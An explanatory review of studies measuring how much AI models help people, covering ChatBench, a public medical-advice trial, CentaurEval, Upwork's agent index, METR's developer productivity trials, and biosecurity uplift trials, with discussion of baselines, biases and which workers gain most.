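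### Turning exam questions into conversations

An ordinary MMLU test gives the model the full question and four possible answers, but people who consult a chatbot rarely give it that much information. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured how much this matters, using 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement.

In the main study, 650 crowd workers each answered 12 questions, three alone and nine with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b and did not tell them which. They also blocked copying, so people had to type out the question or put it in their own words. Some people had to try each question themselves before using the chatbot, while others could use it right away. Everyone earned five dollars, plus ten cents for each correct answer.

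About half of the average difference between standalone and team scores came from the format of the standalone test. Leaderboards often make a model reply with a single letter, and scores in that format differed from the team scores by an average of 21 percentage points. When Chang and colleagues let the models answer freely and extracted the chosen option from the reply, the average difference fell to 10 points.

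The table uses the free-answer scores and the people who went straight to the chatbot.

| Model and subject | Person alone | Model alone | Team | Uplift | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, elementary maths | 78% | 99% | 92% | 14 | −7 |
| GPT-4o, high-school maths | 41% | 85% | 70% | 29 | −15 |
| GPT-4o, college maths | 28% | 73% | 52% | 24 | −21 |
| GPT-4o, physics | 55% | 97% | 84% | 29 | −13 |
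| GPT-4o, moral scenarios | 73% | 72% | 79% | 6 | 6 |
| Llama, elementary maths | 81% | 88% | 86% | 5 | −2 |
| Llama, high-school maths | 45% | 64% | 62% | 17 | −2 |
| Llama, college maths | 40% | 41% | 46% | 6 | 5 |
| Llama, physics | 46% | 62% | 67% | 21 | 5 |
| Llama, moral scenarios | 79% | 49% | 72% | −7 | −7 |

People scored much higher in mathematics and physics with GPT-4o than without it, but still well below GPT-4o alone. The three positive synergies are all small enough to be due to chance. Working alone, GPT-4o outscored Llama by an average of 25 points. Its lead shrank to 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and to 5 among those who answered before using it. People with GPT-4o still scored at least as high as people with Llama in every subject.

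The transcripts help to explain the smaller lead. In more than 300 conversations, people got a question wrong that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 of its standalone attempts. According to a separate copy of GPT-4o that classified these conversations, the model gave the right answer in only 36% of them, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. People had often asked a related but different question, or left out a fact needed to solve the problem. The arithmetic of rescues and spoils assumes that the AI gives the same answer whether or not a person is involved, but in most of these conversations the person had no correct answer to override.

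Asking poor questions reduced people's accuracy less with Llama because they also caught more of its mistakes. Across both models, people who had first answered alone corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using the chatbot and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

Chang and colleagues blocked copying partly because people with their own questions usually have no text to copy. This is true of someone wondering about a headache, but a student with a homework sheet or a programmer with an error message can paste it in, and would probably score closer to what the model scores alone.

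### Medical advice for the public

People asking about symptoms must also decide which ones to mention. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do this. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, covering conditions from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the best course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

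The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, who read up to two scenarios each as if they were the patient. They chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Three randomly assigned groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service website. Each group supplied 600 responses.

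Given the full scenarios, the models alone named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group, who used their usual sources, chose the right action about as often as the people using chatbots, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

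Information got lost in both directions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, far less often than when they had the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out important details. People also failed to use much of what the models told them, and their final answers included a relevant condition only about half as often as the conversations did. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 39% were correct, hardly better than if people had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

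The scoring may exaggerate how much better the models did alone at identifying conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favors longer answers. People listed only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models listed more when working alone, some of their advantage came from that. The course of action doesn't have this problem because each answer was a single choice. GPT-4o alone chose correctly 64.7% of the time, at least 20 percentage points more than any group of people using a model.

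Exam results poorly predicted how well people performed with the models. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while its users scored below 20% on the scenario. Simulated patients did not reliably predict users' results either.

The participants were healthy enough to fill in a survey and were reading about someone else's symptoms. The study ended in October 2024, and today's models have more medical knowledge, but the models in the study could already name a relevant condition over 90% of the time. Users would benefit most from a model that asks for missing symptoms, as a doctor does, and makes its main conclusion hard to overlook. Bean and colleagues leave open whether newer models' higher exam scores would lead to better results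 for users.

### CentaurEval and tasks that AI alone fails

These studies all added people to tasks that a model could attempt alone, but the *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a contest meant for teams from the start. Teams of up to four people worked on data-science problems with any AI tools they chose. The organisers later ran AI systems alone and placed their scores in the same ranking. The results include *T* and *M* but not *H*.

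*CentaurEval*, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, measured all three scores. Its designers wrote 45 templates for programming problems, five for each combination of three difficulty levels and three kinds of job: software development, machine learning and data science. An AI agent fills in a template's details, such as the amount of data, the function names and a fictional company, so people can work on new versions of the same problem.

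A template could enter the benchmark only if current models almost always failed it:

- Claude Sonnet 4 solved at most 1 of 20 versions, and
- GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved at most 1 of 10.

One problem is based on a puzzle game in which the player removes matching pairs from a grid and the remaining pieces fall into the gaps. The instructions don't explain what happens when a column is empty, and refer the programmer to an old script that works but is far too slow. Working alone, the AI copied the script's method and ran out of time. A participant told it to drop that approach and keep removing any pair it could find. This was still too slow until the AI suggested rechecking only the rows and columns that had just changed. It then wrote about 200 lines of code, and the participant found most of the remaining bugs.

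The participants were 45 students and recent graduates in computing who regularly used coding agents. Each did two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, running Claude Sonnet 4. The designers balanced the order of the tasks and spread them over two sessions a day apart. They also ran the AI without participants on 450 fixed tasks, once with no intervention and once with a researcher who corrected procedural failures but did not help solve the tasks.

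| Condition | Attempts | Passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 450 | 0.67% | 0.23% to 1.94% |
| AI alone, procedural failures fixed | 450 | 2.89% | 1.70% to 4.88% |
| Person alone | 90 | 18.89% | 12.1% to 28.2% |
| Person with AI | 90 | 31.11% | 22.5% to 41.3% |

People passed 17 of 90 tasks alone and 28 of 90 with AI. The intervals overlap, but the same people worked both ways, and in a test that accounts for this, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance is about 0.7%. The intervals are probably a little too narrow, because they treat the 90 attempts as independent when each person made two of them.

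Most of the improvement came on hard tasks. With AI, passes rose from 2 to 7 out of 30 on hard tasks, but only from 11 to 13 out of 30 on easy ones. Teams failed when the person accepted the AI's misreading of the problem or let it pursue a bad approach for over 40 of the 60 minutes before checking.

The AI's score of 0.67% is a poor measure of its ability, because the designers kept only the tasks it failed. With *M* close to zero, synergy and uplift are the same 12 points, so the positive synergy doesn't show how common synergy is in ordinary programming. The uplift is better evidence, because the rule for admitting tasks did not require that people do better with AI. But the tasks include tedious parts that people can hand over to the AI, which favours a positive result.

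The benchmark also used the models available in Copilot in July 2025, and much stronger ones have since been released. *CentaurEval* acknowledges that whether a task needs a person depends on the model, and expects AI to solve some of its tasks alone in time. Because the 450 fixed tasks are public, anyone can cheaply test a newer model on them without human help. If it passes many of them, those templates no longer meet the admission rule. A new team score would require new participants, because the 31.11% score is for people working with Claude Sonnet 4.

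### Upwork's index

According to Upwork's *Human+Agent Productivity Index*, working with people raised AI agents' completion rate on simple jobs by "up to 70%". Upwork runs a marketplace where clients hire freelancers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that people still add value. The index draws on *UpBench*, which Upwork's own staff wrote.

The benchmark has 322 jobs, such as translating a web page into Italian or compiling a list of American bank branches. Freelancers had already completed them for paying clients, and nine in ten of the jobs had budgets between $10 and $200. For each job, an expert freelancer wrote 5 to 20 pass-or-fail criteria. An agent attempted the job, and a freelancer marked the result against the criteria and explained what was wrong. The agent could then use these comments to try again. A job counted as complete only if the result met every criterion labelled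 critical or important.

| Agent's model | Complete at first attempt | Complete after feedback | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 71% |

The 70% in the headline corresponds to GPT-5's relative gain, a rise of 14 percentage points. Claude gained nearly as many points from a starting score twice as high.

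Some of this gain may not have come from the feedback. The agents retried only jobs they had failed, so a second attempt could raise the completion rate but never lower it. Upwork's researchers acknowledge that they did not test retries without feedback. GPT-5 failed about 80% of the jobs at first. If retrying without feedback had fixed one in ten of those failures, that would account for about 8 of the 14 points.

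The freelancers also only reviewed the work and did none of it themselves. They told the agent which criteria it had failed, then marked it again on the same criteria. This estimates *T* − *M*, how much a reviewer helps an agent. It can't give uplift or synergy because there are no scores for freelancers working alone under the same criteria. Upwork also left out complex and open-ended jobs, which make up most of the work on its site, because it considers them unsuitable for agents.

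### Whether standalone scores predict team scores

Standalone scores poorly predicted how well people would do with a model, but they were more useful for ranking models, especially when the scores were far apart. CodeLlama-7b was the weakest model on HumanEval and the least helpful to programmers, and GPT-4o beat Llama-3.1-8b both with people and without them. On Upwork's jobs, Claude kept a clear lead after feedback, while GPT-5 and Gemini, which had scored almost the same before it, reversed order. Standalone scores were less useful in the medical study, where the models alone scored from 48.8% (Llama 3) to 64.7% (GPT-4o) on choosing a course of action, but none of the groups using them differed significantly from the control group.

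It is harder still to predict which questions people will get right. In the data from Chang and colleagues, the correlation between the model's accuracy on a question and the team's was about 0.45. Random variation in the scores can't explain this, because the correlation would still have been about 0.9 if people had simply reproduced the model's performance. Adding the scores of people working alone raised the correlation to between 0.55 and 0.63, so the two standalone scores together account for at most about 40% of the variation in team scores from question to question.

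Each of these studies compared two to seven models, too few to show how far ahead a model must be on standalone tests before it reliably helps people more. They do support using standalone tests as a first screen, as Kulveit and colleagues propose, as long as the screen removes only models that are far behind. If two models are a few points apart, a buyer has to try both with people to find out which helps them more.

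## Randomized trials of AI uplift at work and in safety testing

Benchmarks with real participants usually set short problems written by researchers, whereas programmers at work fix faults in code they may have known for years, and a colleague reviews the result. In 2025, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which tests AI models, measured uplift on this kind of work. When it tried to repeat the experiment with better AI, so many developers objected to working without AI that it had to look for another method.

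### The 2025 trial of open-source developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 open-source developers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real issues to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each issue. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

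Because the coin flip assigned tasks and not people, the comparison was largely free of differences in skill, as in the radiologists' reader studies. Listing the issues first also mattered. Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or submitted changes, and both can rise without more work getting done, since AI may write longer code or people may split their work into smaller pieces. Here the work was fixed and the researchers measured the time:

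change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The developers finished 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without it, and the issues with AI allowed took 19% longer. The raw average times differed by 34%, but the AI-allowed issues happened to be somewhat harder, judging by forecasts made before random assignment. The 19% estimate adjusts for this.

Almost everyone had expected the opposite.

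| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time the issues actually took, whether or not they could use AI. They could therefore predict fairly well which issues would take longer, even though they misjudged how AI affected the time.

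The slowdown is surprising because the developers could choose not to use AI, so anyone who wanted to finish quickly and knew when AI helped should not have lost time. Most likely, they kept using it where it didn't help. They accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Screen recordings showed them spending a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and checking. They also lost more time on issues they knew well. However, some said that AI made the work less tiring, and they may have accepted a slower pace in exchange for this benefit, which completion times don't measure.

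Becker and colleagues warn against applying their result from mature projects to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may save a lot of time. In an earlier trial by Sida Peng and others, developers wrote a basic web server 56% faster with AI. That task is unlike most programming, and the model's training data probably included a lot of similar code. The trial in mature projects also covers a special case.

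The developers' mistaken belief is a reason to doubt surveys, the easiest alternative to a trial. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the measure. AI had improved greatly by then, so large gains are plausible. But the developers in the 2025 trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, even though they had just spent weeks on the task.

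### When developers would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. It still assigned each task at random but now paid developers $50 an hour. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data were an unreliable guide to the effect of AI. By then the trial had covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

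| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero. The trial was also missing many of the people and tasks that AI probably helps most, which was a bigger problem than the statistical noise.

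Random assignment makes a fair comparison among the tasks that developers submit, but it provides no information about those they hold back. Suppose a developer has equal numbers of two kinds of task, and every task takes 10 hours by hand. AI cuts the first kind to 9 hours and the second to 2. If she submits them all, a trial should find that AI cuts the average time by 45%. If she holds back half of the second kind, it should find a cut of 33%, and if she holds back all of them, 10%. Between 30% and 50% of the participants METR (2026) surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One described avoiding issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours by hand.

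Refusals to take part have the same effect. Developers who expect AI to help them most are the most likely to refuse, because they would have to work without it on half their tasks. If they are even roughly right about their own gains, the trial underestimates the speed-up for developers as a whole.

The pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse, because the lower rate compensates people for fewer of the extra hours they spend on tasks without AI. The cut also makes the two trials harder to compare, because the models improved at the same time.

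Some developers accepted tasks but didn't finish those randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of them. In principle, this is more damaging than holding tasks back, because it removes tasks only from the group done without AI. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, unaided work looks faster than it is, and the trial again underestimates the speed-up.

Running several AI agents at once could bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose an agent works on one issue for an hour while the developer works on another. If she reports the full hour for both, the trial counts some of her time twice and AI looks slower than it is. If she reports only the ten minutes she spent on instructions and review, she may leave out the time she lost switching between issues, and AI looks faster than it is. Differences in quality could also bias the estimate either way. Some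 developers said the finished work differed with AI, for example in how much testing or documentation they wrote, so equal times did not always mean equal work.

METR thought the missing people and tasks were the main problem, and that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the speed-up. It described the data as only very weak evidence of how large the speed-up had become. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) went a little further, stating that the new data suggest a material acceleration. That is probably true of the developers, but the argument depends more on the likely direction of the biases and on what participants told METR than on the measured times.

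Better AI also changes which tasks people attempt. In later work, METR separates uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in the value of the work. Suppose a programmer uses AI to build a chart tool in one hour that would have taken her 20 hours by hand. She is 20 times as fast on that task. But she never thought the tool was worth 20 hours, and if it is worth only two hours of her usual work, AI has doubled the value of what she produces in that hour. When participants bring their own tasks to a trial, researchers can confuse the speedup with the gain in value.

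METR considered several alternatives. It could pay more and run shorter, more intensive trials, so that people would accept the rules. It could assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. This would remove the temptation to hold back particular tasks, but even more of AI's keenest users would refuse to join, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect. It could also study records of ordinary work instead of running experiments. In METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng analyzed 5,305 transcripts from its technical staff to try to put an upper limit on the productivity gain. A transcript records what the person did with AI, but someone still has to estimate how long the same work would have taken without it.

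### One task, two models and no control group

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which every participant worked on the same task, making a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two AI models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active human time.

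People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Dividing 8 by 4.4 gives the reported speed-up of 1.8 times. In terms of the centaur production function, with tokens left aside,

*f*(Fable 5, 4.4 hours) = *f*(Opus 4.6, 8 hours)

METR compares how long two teams take to reach the same score, while a leaderboard compares their scores after the same amount of time. The figure of 1.8 is therefore a ratio of times taken, and doesn't mean that the Fable group's scripts ran 1.8 times as fast. The ratio might also differ for an easier or harder target score.

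This design addresses most of the problems in the earlier trial. Participants don't have to give up AI, so its keenest users have no special reason to refuse to take part. They also don't choose the task, so they can't hold back the ones that suit AI. Counting active human time should also help with agents that run while the person does something else, provided that participants record it accurately. But the result depends on a single task, which suits AI agents well because they can run the script and see at once whether a change made it faster.

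The larger loss is that the pilot doesn't measure *H*, so, like an A/B test of two models, it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. If people with Opus 4.6 work twice as fast as people without AI, then people with Fable 5 work 3.6 times as fast as people without AI. If Opus 4.6 instead slows people by a fifth, people with Fable 5 work only 1.44 times as fast. That difference matters to METR, which wants to know how much AI accelerates AI research.

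Researchers could try to recover the missing baseline by linking trials that each compare a new model with the one before it, back to an old trial that had a no-AI group. Errors build up along the chain, so if four links are each independently uncertain by about 20%, the combined estimate is uncertain by about 40%. The linked trials must also involve similar people and tasks, but tasks hard enough to challenge people with Fable 5 may be too hard for people with no AI.

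A test of uplift on a fixed task could instead keep a small no-AI group and pay it well. People might accept eight hours without AI more readily than months without it, especially if they could use it again the next day. Researchers would also need to run each model alone to learn whether the participants' hours added anything. If Fable 5 could produce an equally fast script without help, a drop in human time from eight hours to 4.4 would greatly understate how much time a company could save.

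### An AI or a colleague

A no-AI group is easier to recruit when the work lasts a day and an employer organises it. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Lakhani and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered field experiment that compared individuals and pairs, with and without AI. In total, 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble developed ideas for new products in one-day workshops in 2024. Each pair had one member from research and development and one from the commercial side.

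The 2025 working paper gave the following effect sizes for the quality of the proposals, measured against one person without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 0.37 |
| Two people | 0.24 | 0.39 |

AI therefore improved the average proposal by 0.37 standard deviations for people working alone, but by only 0.15 for pairs. Adding a second person improved it by 0.24 without AI and by 0.02 with AI. On average, AI and a colleague were close substitutes for this task. An ordinary uplift trial could not have shown this, because it would have included only the top row of the table.

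An average may be the wrong measure for new products, though, since a company needs only a few very good ideas. Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce proposals ranked in the top tenth. The experiment also found that without AI, researchers tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. This difference largely disappeared with AI.

None of the four groups was the AI working alone, so the experiment measures uplift but not synergy. The AI might have written equally good proposals unaided, in which case it could have replaced both people instead of just the second.

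### What safety frameworks mean by uplift

AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out which model capabilities trigger stronger safeguards. For biological and chemical weapons, these thresholds are essentially about uplift. In 2025, the threshold in Anthropic's policy was whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use such weapons. The threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was whether a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

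Neither definition sets a numerical threshold. If a trial finds that a model doubles the success rate at some laboratory task, the developer must still decide whether doubling is "significant" or "meaningful". The starting rate also matters, because doubling from 1% to 2% adds one success for every hundred people who try, while doubling from 40% to 80% adds 40.

OpenAI's choice of a 2021 baseline is one answer to the disappearing control group. If each new model were always compared with whatever people already use, it might look only slightly more dangerous than the last, even if the total risk had risen a lot. A fixed date prevents this in principle, but it is harder to apply in an experiment. Researchers can't give participants the internet of 2021, so they can only block chatbots on today's internet.

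Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, call uplift poorly defined and recommend starting from an explicit threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they want and what resources they have. Depending on the attacker, the right outcome to measure is either whether they finish at all or how much they produce. This sensible advice implies that no single uplift figure can describe how dangerous a model is, since the same model may help one kind of attacker a lot and another hardly at all.

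### Novices in the laboratory

Most early tests of biological uplift asked people to answer questions or write plans. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a large test of this kind, with eight sets of computer-based problems and up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

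Such results leave open whether the same people could do the work by hand. Active Site, an American research group, tested this in the summer of 2025 and reported the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of the time. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological answers. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together represented the skills needed to produce a virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

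The researchers blocked AI on the control group's computers and on the network. Only four of the group's 76 members reported any use of AI for the study, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. So researchers can still maintain a no-AI group for eight weeks. Perhaps it helps that novices in a laboratory have no habit of using AI for the work to give up.

The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing a core series of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). None of the individual tasks showed a significant difference either. Growing cells came closest to significance, with 68.8% succeeding with AI and 55.3% without. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference on that task was significant (79.7% against 62.5%), but this is weaker evidence than the full comparison because access to AI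 may affect who keeps attending.

With so few people finishing, the trial could have missed a large effect. By a standard approximation, a trial of this size would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference if AI had raised the completion rate for the core series to about 20%, three times the control group's rate. The interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI either considerably reducing novices' chances of finishing or more than doubling them.

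Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% probability that the effect is positive. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of people completed the step with AI than without it. AI seems to have helped people start the tasks and get further in them, but it didn't help many more people finish within eight weeks.

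*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio and from RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. When the trial came out, some commentators had attributed the difference between a ratio of 4.16 at the computer and about 1.4 in the laboratory to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing, but some novices were failing before their manual skill mattered. Several of the consequential mistakes have disappeared in 2026 models, so a new trial might find more uplift.

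It is uncertain how much more newer models would help people. Rodriguez and colleagues show that these models give better advice on parts of the work, but not that people do the work better with them. In the trial, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and people with AI thought less of the AI's help as the weeks went by. Correct advice may change their minds, but they would still have to carry it out.

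### Rich description or statistical power

In a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology to carry out a common, harmless three-day procedure. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five had only the internet. Three of the five with AI completed the procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

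If AI made no difference and four of the ten participants were going to succeed anyway, chance alone would put at least three of those four in the AI group about 26% of the time. With five people in each group, statistical significance required a difference of at least four successes. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, which made the comparison even harder to interpret.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop designing uplift studies for statistical power. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure, for formal hypothesis tests to make sense. They would rather observe a few people closely, divide the work into stages that each person can attempt even after failing an earlier one, and record what happens at each stage. They want to learn how a model helps and where a safeguard could stop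 misuse without obstructing legitimate work.

In their early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Participants found the video and audio distracting and went back to text. With o1 this problem went away, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. Developers could use these observations, which a completion rate would not capture.

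The argument against statistical power is less convincing. Variation between people is the reason to randomize many of them, because with only five in a group, one gifted participant can create or erase an apparent effect. Close observation can show that a model helped someone solve a particular problem, but it can't measure uplift because it doesn't show how often that person would have solved the problem with a search engine.

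The Active Site trial had 15 times as many participants and still could not measure its main outcome with any precision, because the full series was too difficult. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that almost nobody in the control group can finish, so that there is room for AI to help. Active Site used such a task, but almost nobody in the AI group could finish it either. For a trial of practical size, it is better to use a task, or a stage of one, that a fair number of people can complete with the model's help.

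The two approaches also work well together. Active Site randomized its participants, tracked their progress step by step, and kept their conversations with the models. The randomization gave an imprecise estimate of the effect, and SecureBio and RAND later found evidence about its causes in the conversations.

An imprecise estimate should count against a model more in safety testing than in a purchasing decision. A company deciding whether to buy a coding assistant can wait for evidence that it helps, so it looks at the lower end of the interval. A developer deciding whether to release a model without safeguards has to look at the upper end, because the model might help an attacker that much. In the Active Site trial, which used models from mid-2025, the upper end was 2.6 times the control group's success rate.

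## Which people to measure: novices, experts and AI skill

Active Site's laboratory trial measured novices, while METR's first trial measured developers with about five years' experience on their own projects. Neither trial shows how much the same models would have helped the other group. An uplift figure is therefore meaningful only if the evaluation specifies its reference human, the kind of person whose performance it measures, defined by skill and experience with AI.

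Suppose that two models produce these uplifts, in points.

| | Novices | Experts | Sample with 50% novices | Sample with 30% novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 20 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Model Y | 8 | 10 | 9 | 9.4 |

X wins in the first sample and Y wins in the second, though neither model has changed. If *p* is the share of novices, the two models tie when

20*p* = 8*p* + 10(1 − *p*)

which gives a *p* of about 45%. An organiser who accepts whoever signs up may therefore settle the ranking by accident. A firm of experts that relied on the first sample would buy a model that does nothing for its staff.

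### Who gains most

Customer support provides some of the best evidence that weaker workers gain most from AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. The company gave some of them an assistant based on GPT-3, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. The assistant suggested replies that they could use, edit or ignore, and it raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%. The most skilled fifth showed no significant change in issues resolved per hour, and their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly.

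Managers chose who got the assistant first, so this was not a randomized trial. The researchers compared the change in each worker's results after getting the assistant with the change among colleagues who did not yet have it. A likely reason for the pattern is that the developer had given extra weight to top performers' conversations when training the assistant. Other workers could pick up those habits by using it, but top performers had little to learn from it.

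Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, ran a randomized experiment with 758 management consultants and the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023. About half the consultants developed and marketed an idea for a shoe, a task the researchers chose because GPT-4 could do it well. Graders rated the work of those with GPT-4 32% higher on average than the control group's. Consultants who had scored in the lower half on an earlier task without AI improved most, though the upper half improved too. Some of the gap between the two halves' improvements may be luck, because people who happen to do badly on one task tend to do better on the next, and the comparison included only consultants who had AI.

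The other half worked on a business case in which the spreadsheet pointed to one answer and details in the interview notes pointed to another. Without AI, 84.5% of them got it right, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 and no extra training. AI helped the same kind of expert on one task and hurt them on the other, so an evaluation has to specify the task as well as the person.

In a trial in Kenya, owners of stronger businesses gained more from AI advice. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, randomly assigned 640 small-business owners to receive either a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp or a standard business guide. The adviser had no clear average effect on revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been performing below the median did nearly 10% worse with it, while those above the median did about 15% better.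 The loss was statistically significant, and the gain fell just short of significance.

The 2024 working paper suggested that weaker owners did worse because they asked about harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead attributes the difference to which advice the owners chose to follow. The adviser usually offered three to five suggestions at a time, and the owner had to judge which suited the business.

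Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a randomized trial of mathematics lessons in Sierra Leone in which stronger students also gained most. The trial enrolled 1,763 students in 48 classrooms between October and December 2025. Half of the classrooms used Gemini 2.5 Pro, switching to Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks. Gemini raised test scores by an average of 0.26 standard deviations, and the effect was 0.195 larger for each standard deviation of mathematical skill at the start. A student who started one standard deviation above the average therefore gained about 0.45, while one who started one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. Google suspects that motivation, reading and digital skills held weaker students back.

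However, students in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) took the final test without AI, so the trial measured how much *H* rose after eight weeks of lessons. A stronger student might still gain less than a weaker one when both use Gemini.

Whether weaker or stronger people gain more may depend on how much is left for the person to do. If a model scores 80 alone and everyone simply hands in its answers, someone who would have scored 40 gains 40 points and someone who would have scored 75 gains 5. The weaker person gains more because they started further behind. If people must instead choose among suggestions and carry them out, as the Kenyan owners did, they need some skill to benefit at all. These studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation, but a designer can test it by giving the same people both kinds of task.

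### Recent studies with AI agents

Coding agents, which can write and run whole programs, leave less for the person to do. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared agents with chatbots in a study of 59 computer science students. Agents masked differences in the students' background skill and produced useful code on the first task. But students with agents understood their code less well, so they found it harder to extend, which a test of the first task alone would have missed.

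*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) found that an agent did not help working developers complete more tasks, finish them faster or produce programs that worked better. The study covered two days of work in industry, and many of the developers had little experience with agents. By the second day, code written with the agent had partly caught up in quality and readability with code written without AI, but most of the gap in how well it worked remained. A one-day test would have made the agent look somewhat worse.

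Results for experienced programmers may also reflect how well they already know the work. METR's first trial found that AI slowed developers down, but *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) points out that they worked in familiar code and had probably already made their routines efficient. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites field experiments by Cui and others in which AI raised developers' output by 26% on average, and by more for recent hires. The slowdown and the gain could both be correct.

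### Skill at the task and skill with AI

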